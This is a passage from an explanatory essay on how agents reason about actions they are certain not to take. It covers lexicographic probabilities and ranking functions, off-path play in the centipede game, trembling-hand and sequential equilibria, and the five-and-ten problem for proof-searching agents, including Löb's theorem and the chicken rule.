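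Each of these judgements is coherent on its own, but together they imply that world 2 is four times as likely as world 1, although the two are supposed to be equally likely. No lexicographic system can therefore represent them. Popper functions exclude the example because they require that an agent that can condition on a pair of worlds can also condition on all four.

None of these frameworks defines a probability given an impossible event. Each assigns probabilities to sets of possible worlds, and an impossible event corresponds to the empty set. If an agent's model includes only worlds consistent with arithmetic and its source code, and the code returns 5, then the agent takes the $10 in none of those worlds, and no second level can give that action a positive probability. The designer would have to add impossible worlds, as some philosophers do for counterfactuals. The frameworks therefore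 help only when the agent's model treats an action as logically possible, even if the agent is certain it will not take it.

### Ranking functions

Spohn also developed ranking functions, which he set out at length in his book *The Laws of Belief* (2012). They describe how an agent should revise its beliefs after something happens that it had firmly ruled out. A ranking function κ gives each possible world a whole number that measures how strongly the agent disbelieves it. At least one world has rank 0, which means that the agent does not disbelieve it at all. The rank of a statement is the lowest rank of any world where the statement is true, and the agent believes a statement if its negation has a rank above 0. Conditional ranks come from subtraction:

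κ(B|A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A).

Suppose "takes the $5 and gets $5" has rank 0, "takes the $10 and gets $10" has rank 1, and "takes the $10 and gets $0" has rank 2. The agent believes it will take the $5. Taking the $10 has rank 1, so given that it takes the $10, getting $10 has rank 1 − 1 = 0 and getting nothing has rank 2 − 1 = 1. The agent therefore believes that if it takes the $10, it gets $10. If the designer swaps ranks 1 and 2, the agent still believes it will take the $5, but it believes that taking the $10 would get it nothing.

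Subtraction replaces division because ranks behave like exponents of an infinitesimal ε. A world with rank n corresponds to a probability of roughly εⁿ, and dividing ε² by ε subtracts the exponents, leaving ε.

Ranking functions also let an agent recover from misleading evidence. Suppose the agent looks down and seems to be holding the $10. It can choose how firmly to accept this. If it chooses firmness 3, the worlds where it took the $10 move down to ranks 0 and 1, and the world where it took the $5 moves up to rank 3. If it later learns that it misread the bill, it can reverse the change. An agent that conditions in a lexicographic system cannot return to its original hypothesis, because conditioning permanently removes μ₀.

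Ranks are too coarse to replace probabilities in the expected-utility formula. If the $10 is genuine with probability 0.95 and fake with probability 0.05, both outcomes are serious possibilities and get the same rank, so the agent can't calculate the expected payoff of $9.50 from the ranks alone.

### Recent work on artificial agents

*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) treats machine learning as a series of belief revisions. One of the rules it uses, lexicographic revision, makes every world that fits the new information more plausible than every world that doesn't, and keeps the previous order within each group. If an agent with this rule learns that it has taken the $10, what it expects to get depends on its prior assumptions about which worlds where it takes the $10 are most plausible, as in the ranking example.

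*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) applies lexicographic order to what an agent wants. It studies multi-step decision problems in which rewards are lists of numbers, with earlier entries taking absolute priority over later ones. An agent with such rewards could put avoiding damage ahead of earning money, but it would still need a separate account of what happens after an action that it gives probability zero.

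In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent has beliefs about several causal models and chooses which variables to set and which to observe. It values an action for its immediate utility and for the information the action provides. Because the agent treats an action as an intervention, it doesn't need to condition on the probability of taking that action. Zero probabilities can still affect its choice, because an outcome it considers impossible adds nothing to an action's value, even if that outcome can occur. If such an agent wrongly gave probability zero to the $10 bill being genuine, it would value the bill at nothing and take the $5. It would discover its mistake only if something else led it to take the $10.

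## How does game theory treat moves that rational players never make?

A chess player leaves a knight alone because she would lose her queen if she took it, so neither capture happens. In games, a player's best move often depends in this way on what would follow a move that nobody makes.

Game theorists say such moves lie off the equilibrium path. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Its path is the series of moves the players make when they follow those strategies. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, Stalnaker (1996) writes that game theorists are sometimes puzzled that anything off the path matters, since the players know it won't happen.

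### A three-move centipede game

Robert Rosenthal's centipede game is the usual example. In the three-move form of the version in Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998), Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again. At each move, the player can stop, which ends the game, or continue. The payoffs, here in dollars, depend on who stops first.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at her first move | $2 | $1 |
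| Bob stops | $1 | $4 |
| Ann stops at her second move | $4 | $3 |
| Nobody stops | $3 | $6 |

Backward induction solves the game by starting from the end:

1. At her second move, Ann gets $4 if she stops and $3 if she continues, so she stops.
2. Bob expects this. He gets $4 if he stops and $3 if he continues, so he stops.
3. Ann expects Bob to stop. At her first move, she gets $2 if she stops and $1 if she continues, so she stops.

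The game ends at once with $2 for Ann and $1 for Bob, although both would prefer $4 for Ann and $3 for Bob. The loss grows with the length of the game. In Aumann's version with 100 moves, the players get $102 and $101 if neither ever stops, but Ann still takes $2 at the start under backward induction.

Ann's choice depends entirely on the conditional "if I continued, Bob would stop". If Bob would continue instead, she could get $4 by continuing now and stopping at her second move. But she stops, so the antecedent is false and no one observes what Bob would have done.

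### Choosing well at moves that never come

Theorists would like to derive this result from the assumption that the players are rational. The natural way to state the assumption is that at each move, if play reaches it, the player chooses well. Aumann calls this material rationality when the "if" is a material conditional. The requirement for each move is then

play does not reach the move, or the player chooses well there.

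Once Ann stops, the first half of the requirement is true of Bob's move, so Bob meets the requirement whatever he planned. He could have planned to continue and give up a dollar, or to toss a coin. Ann also meets the requirement at her second move, even if she would have taken $3 over $4. Backward induction relies on good choices at exactly these two moves.

Surprisingly, the material reading is still enough for the centipede game if the players' rationality is common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* defines a fact as common knowledge when it is true, all the players know it, they all know that they all know it, and so on without end. Aumann's proof asks how far play could get. Applied to the three-move game, it has two steps:

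1. Suppose play reached Ann's second move. She would stop there, and Bob would know this when he continued, so he would knowingly have taken $3 over $4. That is a bad choice at a move that play reached, which the assumption rules out. Play therefore never reaches Ann's second move, and both players know it.
2. Suppose play reached Bob's move. Since play goes no further, he would stop. Ann would know this when she continued, so she would knowingly have taken $1 over $2. The assumption rules this out too, so Ann stops at her first move.

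The proof never uses what a player would do at a move that play doesn't reach. But it requires judging each choice by what the player knows when making it, and Aumann shows that it fails if choices are judged by what the player knew before the game. In his example, Bob initially can't distinguish two situations. In the first, Ann continues and would then stop at her second move. In the second, she stops immediately but would have continued at her second move. The first situation is the real one, and Bob continues and gets $3, when stopping would have got him $4. Given what he knew before the game, continuing was not a clear mistake, because it would get him $6 in the second situation. But Bob never moves in that situation, so the $6 should not count in favour of his choice.

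Material rationality is not enough in other games. *Epistemic Game Theory* (Pacuit and Roy, 2012) gives an example with the same order of moves. Ann and Bob each get $2 if Ann stops at her first move, $1 if Bob stops, nothing if Ann stops at her second move, and $3 if nobody stops. Under backward induction, both players always continue and get $3 each.

Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann will stop at her first move, that Bob would stop at his, and that Ann would continue at her second. Ann is right to stop, because continuing would get her only $1. Play never reaches the other two moves, so the players satisfy material rationality there automatically. They have common knowledge of material rationality, but each gets a dollar less than they could have.

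### Aumann, Stalnaker and Halpern

Bob's plan is at fault because he knows that Ann would continue at her second move, so continuing would get him $3 and stopping only $1. To rule out such plans, Aumann used a stronger condition, substantive rationality, which requires a player to choose well at every move, including those he knows he will never reach. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), he proved that common knowledge of this condition leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The theorem also needs a condition on ties, because backward induction may otherwise have more than one outcome. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains this condition.

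In the second game, the proof follows the steps of backward induction. Ann would continue at her second move because $3 is more than nothing. Bob knows this, so he would continue, and Ann knows that, so she continues at her first move.

In 1987, Binmore claimed that rational players would not necessarily stick to their backward-induction strategies after somebody had deviated from them. Aumann summarizes a common form of this objection for the centipede game. The argument that common knowledge of rationality makes Ann stop depends on what Bob would do if she continued. But if she continued, the players' rationality would no longer be common knowledge, so the argument would lose its basis. Aumann considers this objection unsound, and points out that his proof for the centipede game avoids it anyway.

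Aumann and Stalnaker presented seemingly contradictory theorems at a round table in 1998. As Halpern recalled in a talk, Aumann stated that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution, and Stalnaker then stated that it does not. They appeared to be using the same definitions, and both theorems were correct.

Stalnaker's argument works in the second game. As before, Ann stops, Bob would stop and Ann would continue at her second move, all of which is common knowledge. To judge whether Bob would choose well if play reached his move, Stalnaker considers what Bob would believe at that point. Ann would have just continued although she knew Bob would stop, giving up $2 for $1. Having seen her make one foolish move, Bob might reasonably fear another. If he thinks she will continue at her second move with probability p, continuing is worth 3p to him and stopping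 1, so he should stop if p is less than one-third.

Bob's plan to stop is therefore rational on this reading. Ann's first move is rational because she knows his plan, and she would choose well at her second move by continuing. The players can have common knowledge of all this and still get $2 each. Before the game, Bob is certain that Ann would continue at her second move, and he would lose that certainty only if she surprised him.

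Halpern (2000), in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, traced the disagreement to the counterfactual "if play were to reach this move, the player would choose well". He used a selection function, as in Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, to pick the closest state in which play reaches the move. Pacuit and Roy list his conditions on this function:

- Play reaches the move in the selected state.
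- If play reaches the move in the actual state, the function selects the actual state.
- The players' plans from that move onwards are the same in both states.
- In the selected state, the player considers possible only those plans for the rest of the game that he already considered possible in the actual state.

The example satisfies the first three conditions. In the selected state, Ann would still continue at her second move, but Bob is no longer sure that she would, which violates the fourth condition. Halpern proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction when all four conditions hold. Aumann's model requires more than the fourth condition because it keeps a player's beliefs about the rest of the game completely fixed.

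Halpern's result suggests that Aumann's theorem doesn't follow from rationality alone. The theorem also depends on the assumption that if Ann makes a move Bob was certain she would not make, he learns nothing from it about her later choices. This assumption may be reasonable in some games, but a player who doesn't reason this way isn't obviously irrational.

### Slips and evidence

Aumann and Stalnaker differ over what Bob may do if Ann continues at her first move in the centipede game. Ann stops there on either view, because the counterfactual reading also requires good choices at the moves that play actually reaches. Pacuit and Roy describe two explanations Bob could give if she continued. Either Ann doubts that Bob is rational and has worked out what she will do next, or she has made a mistake. In both cases, the players' rationality was not common knowledge.

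Bob's best reply depends on what he infers from Ann's move about her next one. Suppose he thinks the move was a slip, and that Ann slips at each of her moves independently with probability 0.001. He then expects her to stop at her second move with probability 0.999, so continuing is worth 0.999 × 3 + 0.001 × 6 = $3.003 to him. He therefore stops and takes $4.

Suppose instead that he started with a probability of 0.01 that Ann is the kind of person who always continues, and otherwise expected her to stop except for slips. After she continues, the probability that she is that kind of person is

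0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

Continuing is now worth about $5.73 to Bob, so he continues. This calculation is reliable only if Ann doesn't know about it. If she knew Bob would respond this way, she would have reason to continue at her first move and take $4 at her second, and her first move would be neither a slip nor a sign of an unusual character.

In *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, Balkenborg and Winter show that backward induction requires each player to know that the players are rational at later moves, but not that they were rational at earlier ones. Bob can regard Ann's first move as a blunder and still stop, as long as he is sure she won't blunder again.

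Bob could instead look for a rational explanation of Ann's move. Pacuit and Roy call a belief in rationality "strong" if a player keeps it until he receives information that contradicts it. They report that, on the dominant view, backward induction follows from rationality and common strong belief in rationality, a result they credit to Battigalli and Siniscalchi. Ann's first move in the centipede game does not contradict her rationality, because she may have expected Bob to continue. Bob can therefore keep believing that she is rational and will take the $4 at her second move, so he stops. In Stalnaker's example, he gives up that belief sooner than he has to. If he assumed that Ann had continued because she hoped for $3, he would continue too.

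### Equilibria with small mistakes

Reinhard Selten proposed trembling-hand perfection in 1975 to handle moves that have probability zero. In his model, players may tremble, meaning they choose a move by mistake, so every available move has some small positive probability. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for at least one sequence of mistake probabilities that shrinks to zero, each player's strategy is always a best reply to the others' strategies with the mistakes included. In a game with several moves, a player trembles independently at each one, so one mistake is no evidence that the same player will make another. Bob's calculation with slips of 0.001 works this way, which is why it agrees with backward induction.

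David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced sequential equilibrium in 1982. It describes beliefs as well as strategies. Whenever a player might have to move, the equilibrium specifies how likely he thinks each possible history of the game is. These beliefs have to meet two conditions:

- Sequential rationality: each player's strategy is best from every point onwards, given his beliefs there, even at points that play never reaches.
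- Consistency: the beliefs are the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives when every move has a small positive probability and the mistakes shrink to zero.

Sequential equilibrium uses trembles (small probabilities of mistakes) only to work out beliefs, while Selten's test also requires each strategy to be a best reply to the trembles themselves. Suppose Ann can take $10 or let Bob move, in which case she gets $10 if he plays correctly and less if he makes a mistake. In a sequential equilibrium she may do either, because Bob makes no mistakes in the limit. Under Selten's test she has to take the $10, because Bob might make a mistake.

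Neither definition specifies which mistakes are more likely, and the answer can depend on which ones are. Suppose Ann can take $2 and end the game, or press one of two buttons, X and Y. If she presses a button, Bob learns that she did but not which one, and he has to guess. The table gives Ann's payoff first and Bob's second.

| Ann's move | Bob guesses X | Bob guesses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the $2 | $2, $0 | $2, $0 |
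| Presses X | $3, $1 | $0, $0 |
| Presses Y | $1, $0 | $0, $1 |

In one equilibrium, Ann presses X and Bob guesses X. In another, Ann takes the $2 because Bob would guess Y. Bob never gets to guess in the second equilibrium, so his belief about the buttons must come from the trembles. If Ann presses Y by mistake with probability 0.01 and X with probability 0.0001, then a pressed button is Y with probability 0.01/0.0101, or about 0.99. Bob should guess Y, and Ann is right to take the $2. If the probabilities are swapped, Bob should guess X, and Ann can then get $3 by pressing X, so taking the $2 is no longer an equilibrium.

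As the probabilities of both mistakes approach zero, only their ratio affects the result. This ratio serves the same function as the second level of a lexicographic probability system.

The first set of trembles passes both technical tests, but it is hard to believe if Ann pressed the button on purpose. Pressing Y gets her at most $1, less than the $2 she could have taken, while pressing X might get her $3. If Bob treats her move as deliberate, he should infer that she pressed X. Game theorists call this forward induction, which means inferring a player's later or hidden moves from what she has already given up.

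### A machine that surprises itself

A machine choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill has no opponent, but it can be in Bob's position when it considers an action it is certain it won't take. Suppose it is certain it will take the $5. If it treats taking the $10 as a slip, it assumes that its arm moved the wrong way and that nothing else changed. The $10 bill is still worth $10, so the machine can conclude that it should take it.

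The machine might instead treat taking the $10 as evidence about itself. It could reason that only a damaged machine would take the $10, and that a damaged machine would probably drop or tear the bill. It would then value the $10 at close to zero and take the $5. Bob reasons the same way in Stalnaker's example when he infers from one foolish move that Ann may make another. Unlike Bob, who has seen Ann move, the machine draws its conclusion about an action it never takes.

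Treating an unexpected action as a slip works better in the choice between the two bills, but in the twin prisoner's dilemma it makes the machine defect, as CDT recommends, because a slip in one machine does not affect its copy. A machine that treats its own cooperation as evidence about the program it shares with its copy will cooperate, as EDT recommends. A game theorist can try several kinds of tremble and report which equilibria survive each, but the machine needs a single score for each action, so its designer has to specify what an unexpected action would be evidence of.

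## How can a proof-searching agent be led to the worse action?

An agent that relies on formal proof can read its own program and its environment's, and look for theorems about what each action leads to. It therefore does not have to decide what a surprising action would be evidence of. Demski and Garrabrant show that such an agent can still take the $5 because of a valid proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA), even though nearly all mathematicians believe that PA proves only true statements.

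### The two programs

The universe is again the program U(), which returns 10 if A() = 10 and 5 if A() = 5. The agent A() now has three instructions:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof with x greater than y, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

The agent takes the $10 by default and takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that the $5 pays more. A programmer reading U() would expect the search to fail, because the $10 pays more.

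To carry out the search, A() needs the text of both programs, including its own. It can get its own text by quining, a technique named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The program stores a template with a gap in it, and fills the gap with the template itself. An English version is: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows this instruction prints the instruction. The template is needed because a complete copy of the program inside itself would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. The agent's template contains the text of both A() and U(). Since PA can encode programs as numbers, the agent can then write "A() = 5" as a statement of arithmetic.

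### Löb's theorem

The statement "PA proves P" is itself a statement of arithmetic, which logicians write as □P. Löb's theorem, from 1955, concerns statements of the form "if P is provable, then P". If PA proves such a statement, it also proves P:

□(□P → P) → □P

This is surprising because "if P is provable, then P" sounds like a harmless expression of trust in PA. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Most people would agree that if PA proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true. But if PA could prove that sentence, it could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only for statements P that it can prove anyway.

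The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. A result called the diagonal lemma, which does for arithmetic what quining does for programs, supplies a sentence ψ that PA can prove equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then P". Assume that PA proves □P → P. The argument then has five steps:

1. Suppose ψ is provable. Then "if ψ is provable, then P" is provable too, because it is equivalent to ψ.
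2. If ψ has a proof, PA can check that proof, so "ψ is provable" is also provable. Together with step 1, this makes P provable.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves □ψ → □P. Adding the assumption □P → P gives □ψ → P.
4. But □ψ → P is equivalent to ψ, so PA has now proved ψ.
5. Since PA has proved ψ, it can also prove □ψ. By step 3, it proves P.

### The spurious proof

Let P be the statement "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)". It says that the $5 pays $5 and the $10 pays nothing. PA can reason about P as follows:

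1. Suppose P is provable, and that the agent searches long enough to find the proof.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0. The agent has a proof with x greater than y, so A() = 5.
3. U() therefore returns 5, so "A() = 5 → U() = 5" is true.
4. A() does not return 10, so "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is true because its antecedent is false.
5. Both conditionals are true, so P is true.

These steps use only the text of the two programs and basic logic, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this proof spurious. The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the $5.

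The argument doesn't require PA to prove that everything it proves is true, which PA can't do if it is consistent. It needs PA to prove □P → P for only one statement P, and PA can do this because the agent's code responds to a proof of P by taking the action that makes P true.

Step 4 relies on the material conditional. "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is true because A() returns 5, regardless of what the $10 bill is worth. A standard counterfactual with this antecedent would also be true, because the antecedent is logically impossible.

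The agent can take the $5 without believing anything false. It can also prove "A() = 10 → U() = 10" by reading U(), and this is consistent with the spurious conditional about the $10. Proving this has no effect because the agent returns 5 if it finds any proof with x greater than y. Searching for longer doesn't help either, because an agent that stops before it reaches the spurious proof takes the $10 by default, while one that searches long enough to find it takes the $5.

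### From Slepnev's agent to the five-and-ten problem

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev described an early agent of this kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), which formalized ideas behind updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT is a family of rules that choose a whole policy based on what follows if the agent's algorithm produces it. Slepnev's agent looks for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form "A() = a → U() = u", then takes the action with the highest u it has found.

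Slepnev wanted to show that a deterministic program can consider several actions even though it can logically take only one. He argued that the theorem that determines the agent's choice must be true because the agent makes the theorem's antecedent true. If the agent could derive a contradiction from an action it doesn't take, it could also prove that the action pays an enormous sum. It would then take the action, and PA would have proved something false.

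This is a good argument that the agent won't choose a bill because of a spuriously high payoff, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a proof of the $10 bill's correct payoff. If that proof is longer than the limit, the agent may only find a proof of a spuriously low payoff.

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), based on an idea he shared with Vladimir Nesov, Slepnev objected that any limit on proof length is arbitrary, since nothing in the universe program determines it. But without a limit, an agent that stops at the first proof it finds may stop at a "silly" conditional before it reaches a "serious" one. His new agent uses a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any program eventually stops. A program that searches for a proof of a statement stops only if one exists, so the agent can use the oracle to find out whether PA proves the statement.

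Slepnev tested this agent on Newcomb's problem. The universe program runs A() once to fill the boxes and once to calculate the payoff. PA proves from the program's text alone that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. The oracle alone doesn't rule out other, spurious payoffs, so the agent also follows the chicken rule, under which it immediately takes any action that PA proves it won't take.

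Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Nesov and another LessWrong user asked for a formal example, and Slepnev gave one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). In it, another program gives the agent a proof. The agent checks whether the proof validly shows that some action a leads to a payoff u and that not taking a leads to at most u. If so, the agent takes a. Otherwise, it works out for itself what to do.

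A proof can't quote itself in full, so Slepnev's agent refers to the proof through the program Q() that produces it. Q() searches for a proof of X, the statement that if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most $5. If X is provable, Q() finds a proof and gives it to the agent. The agent confirms the proof is valid and takes the $5, which makes X true. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so X is provable by Löb's theorem and the agent takes the $5.

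Checking proofs does not protect the agent, because the proof that leads it to the worse action is valid. Slepnev concluded that a proof searcher can be unsafe for a UDT agent even if all its proofs are valid, because valid arguments can lead the agent to arbitrary actions.

Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traced the problem to comparing actions. An agent designed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff avoids it by proving only that the action it takes achieves a goal, so the conditional it relies on has a true antecedent. Suppose the goal is to get at least $7. To take the $5, the agent would have to prove "A() = 5 → U() ≥ 7", but taking the $5 would make that statement false.

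Fallenstein points out that the problem returns if an agent has a fallback action and switches when it can prove that another action pays more. To switch from the $10 to the $5, the agent has to prove something about taking the $10, which it then doesn't do. The agent in Demski and Garrabrant's example has this design.

### Search order and proof length

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the $10 the default and the $5 the action that requires a proof. They also consider an agent that treats the bills equally. It looks for a proof of what both actions lead to, and takes the better action according to the first such proof it finds. Its choice depends on the order in which it searches. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because it can prove the actual payoffs just by reading U().

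Spurious proofs can be short too. Suppose U() computes the payoff for taking the $10 with a long calculation whose result is 10. A genuine proof must now include that calculation. The spurious proof doesn't use that part of U(), so it stays about the same length and can end up much shorter than the genuine one. Slepnev warned in a 2012 post that a designer could cause this failure by accident, for example by having the agent first examine the actions likely to have short proofs. If the calculation's result were 0, the agent might correctly take the $5, but because of a proof that didn't use the calculation.

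A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested that a conditional "if P, then Q" is silly if "not P" or "Q" has a shorter proof than the conditional does. Another participant replied that changing the formal system to make some proofs longer could defeat this test. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* challenges a related conjecture by Garrabrant.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, calculated exactly how the search order affects what one type of agent does. This agent has a halting oracle and a list of possible payoffs for each action. It goes through each list in order, keeps the first payoff that PA proves for that action, and takes the action with the highest kept payoff. If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, every payoff for that action is provable, so the agent keeps the first one on the list. Otherwise,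 it keeps the true payoff.

For the two bills, Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives the following results if the agent takes the $10 when there is a tie.

| First payoff checked for the $5 | First payoff checked for the $10 | Bill the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| $5 or $10 | $0 | $5 |
| $0 | $0 | $10 |
| Any | $5 or $10 | $10 |

The agent fails in the first row because of Löb's theorem. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would value the $10 at 0 and the $5 at 5 or more, so it wouldn't take the $10. PA can prove this conditional, so by the theorem it also proves that the agent won't take the $10. When both lists start with $0, similar reasoning proves that the agent won't take the $5. The agent then correctly takes the $10, but it values the $5 at 0.

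### Proofs of limited length

Löb's original theorem places no limit on the length of a proof, while a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a version for limited searches. Let □ₖP mean that PA proves P in at most k characters, and let p(k) be a statement that depends on k. Suppose PA proves the following for every k in a single theorem:

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

Here f(k) is a limit on proof length that grows quickly enough with k. Then, by Critch's theorem, PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

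How quickly f has to grow depends on how many characters PA needs to prove that a proof of a given length exists. Critch thinks that in practical systems this number is roughly proportional to the length of the original proof. In that case, f(k) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

To apply the theorem to the two bills, suppose the agent checks every proof of up to k characters, and let p(k) be the statement P about the agent with limit k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes p(k) true. The limit f(k) = k grows much faster than the logarithm, so PA proves p(k) once k is large enough.

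This proof is also short enough for the agent to find. PA can prove a general theorem about all large values of k, and substituting the agent's own limit for k then adds roughly as many characters as k has binary digits. Raising the limit from a million characters to a billion increases the number of digits only from 20 to 30. An agent with a large enough limit therefore always finds the spurious proof.

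Critch developed the theorem to study cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of limited length that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the limit is large enough, two copies of FairBot cooperate, because a proof that they will cooperate makes them do so, although they might seem likely to wait for each other until their searches run out. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and at first none gave a correct answer with a valid argument. The self-fulfilling proof benefits both programs here, but in the choice between the bills it costs the agent $5.

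### Is the program really maximizing?

Someone could object that the agent takes the wrong bill only because its program doesn't maximize anything. It returns 5 when it finds a certain kind of proof, and it ignores proofs that favour the $10.

Agents that maximize can fail in the same way as Demski and Garrabrant's program, which does not. Benson-Tilsen's agent scores each action and takes the highest-scoring one, yet it takes the $5 if it checks the payoffs in the wrong order. Slepnev's 2012 agent accepts a proof only if the proof shows that no alternative pays more. Both agents compare the numbers correctly, but the number for the $10 comes from a conditional that is true only because they don't take the $10.

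### Does a limited search block the argument?

The LessWrong post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to the step from "P is provable" to "the agent takes the $5". An agent that stops at the first comparison it proves might find a non-spurious proof before it finds a proof of P. The argument therefore needs a proof in PA that this doesn't happen.

This is a sound objection for an agent that stops at the first comparison. Benson-Tilsen flags two steps in a similar derivation because they require the agent to know a lot about its own search order. If those steps were always allowed, the agent could use the same reasoning to prove that it takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

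The objection doesn't apply to Demski and Garrabrant's program, because it doesn't stop when it finds an honest proof. It keeps looking for a proof with x greater than y, and will find one if its limit is large enough. The post anticipates an agent that ignores other proofs, but describes it as uninteresting because a programmer has told it to look for one arbitrary statement and it can never take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is less contrived, because it looks for any proof that the $5 pays more and takes the $10 if there isn't one within its limit. Still, the failure depends on details of the design. One commenter on the post called the breakdown "not at all inevitable" and said that people usually have to change an algorithm to produce it.

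### Does a little uncertainty block the proof?

Real agents are never completely sure what situation they are in, but this uncertainty does not necessarily prevent the problem. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that is 95% certain it faces the choice between the two bills can still have the problem within that 95%.

An agent that is uncertain about its payoff can still be led to take the $5. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that both bills are worthless. It then looks for proofs about its expected payoff, V = 0.95 × U() + 0.05 × 0, instead of U(). The spurious statement is now "(A() = 5 → V = 4.75) and (A() = 10 → V = 0)". If this is provable, the agent takes the $5. V is then 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, and the conditional about the $10 is true because its antecedent is false. Löb's theorem applies as before. The agent is unsure what the bills are worth, but it can still prove what its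 own program returns. Uncertainty about its own action, for example because its hardware might fail, raises different issues.

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't necessarily help. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world that gives an agent 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent relies on a module that estimates the probability of statements, and the module assigns 99% to both "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent therefore takes action 2, which makes both material conditionals true. The commenter had once thought that a designer could judge such modules by how much probability they give to false statements, but this module would pass that test even though the agent gets 995 less than it could have.

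## Do the repairs for proof-searching agents work?

A spurious proof can mislead an agent only if the agent proves that it will not take the $10 and then doesn't take it. In 2011, Vladimir Nesov suggested the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it will not take an action immediately takes that action. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov recalled an early wording of the rule: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

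### The chicken rule

Slepnev's agent in that post follows three instructions:

1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. If there is no such payoff for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the agent never has to carry out the reckless-looking first instruction. Suppose PA proved A() ≠ 5. The agent would learn from its halting oracle that the proof exists and take the $5, so PA would have proved something false. A sound PA therefore can't prove that the agent will leave the $5, and the same argument applies to the other bill.

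This also prevents spurious conditionals. PA can prove A() = 10 → U() = 10 from the definition of U(). If PA also proved A() = 10 → U() = 0, the two conditionals would imply A() ≠ 10, because U() can't return both 10 and 0. The agent would then take the $10 under the chicken rule, and PA would again have proved something false. The agent therefore finds only the actual payoffs, 5 and 10, and takes the $10.

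Slepnev originally wrote that a proof of A() ≠ a would make PA inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. A theory is unsound if it proves a false statement, but it can still be consistent as long as it never proves both a statement and its negation.

The agent can't use this argument to predict its own choice, because the argument assumes that PA is sound, which PA can't prove. Someone reasoning in a stronger theory can prove that the agent takes the $10. But if PA could prove this, it could also prove A() ≠ 5, and the agent would take the $5. The rule therefore protects the agent by preventing it from proving what it will do.

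Nesov at first thought the rule had solved a long-standing problem, because it guarantees a consistent theory of what follows from each action, including the ones the agent won't take. He later found this less impressive, because a designer could get much the same result by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that PA can't analyse. But the designer would have to find every place in the world where the agent's program runs, which is a large part of the original problem.

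The second instruction also limits what the agent can do. A reader suggested the agent could assign 0 to any action with no provable payoff. Slepnev agreed this would work, but he was reluctant to call the agent optimal when some actions have no provable payoff. He said this often happens in games where the players aren't in symmetrical positions.

### Searching from the best outcome down

Proof-based UDT has much the same protection without a separate chicken rule. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it takes the available policies in a fixed order and checks whether PA proves that the agent gets this outcome if it follows the policy. It returns the first policy for which there is a proof. If there are no proofs, it returns the first policy in that order.

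In the choice between the two bills, the procedure starts with the outcome "gets $10". If it checks the $10 bill first, it finds a PA proof of A() = 10 → U() = 10 and takes the $10. If it checks the $5 bill first, it looks for a PA proof of A() = 5 → U() = 10. Since PA proves A() = 5 → U() = 5, it would then also prove A() ≠ 5. But the agent would respond to the proof by taking the $5. So if PA is consistent, there is no such proof, and the agent moves on to the $10 bill and takes it.

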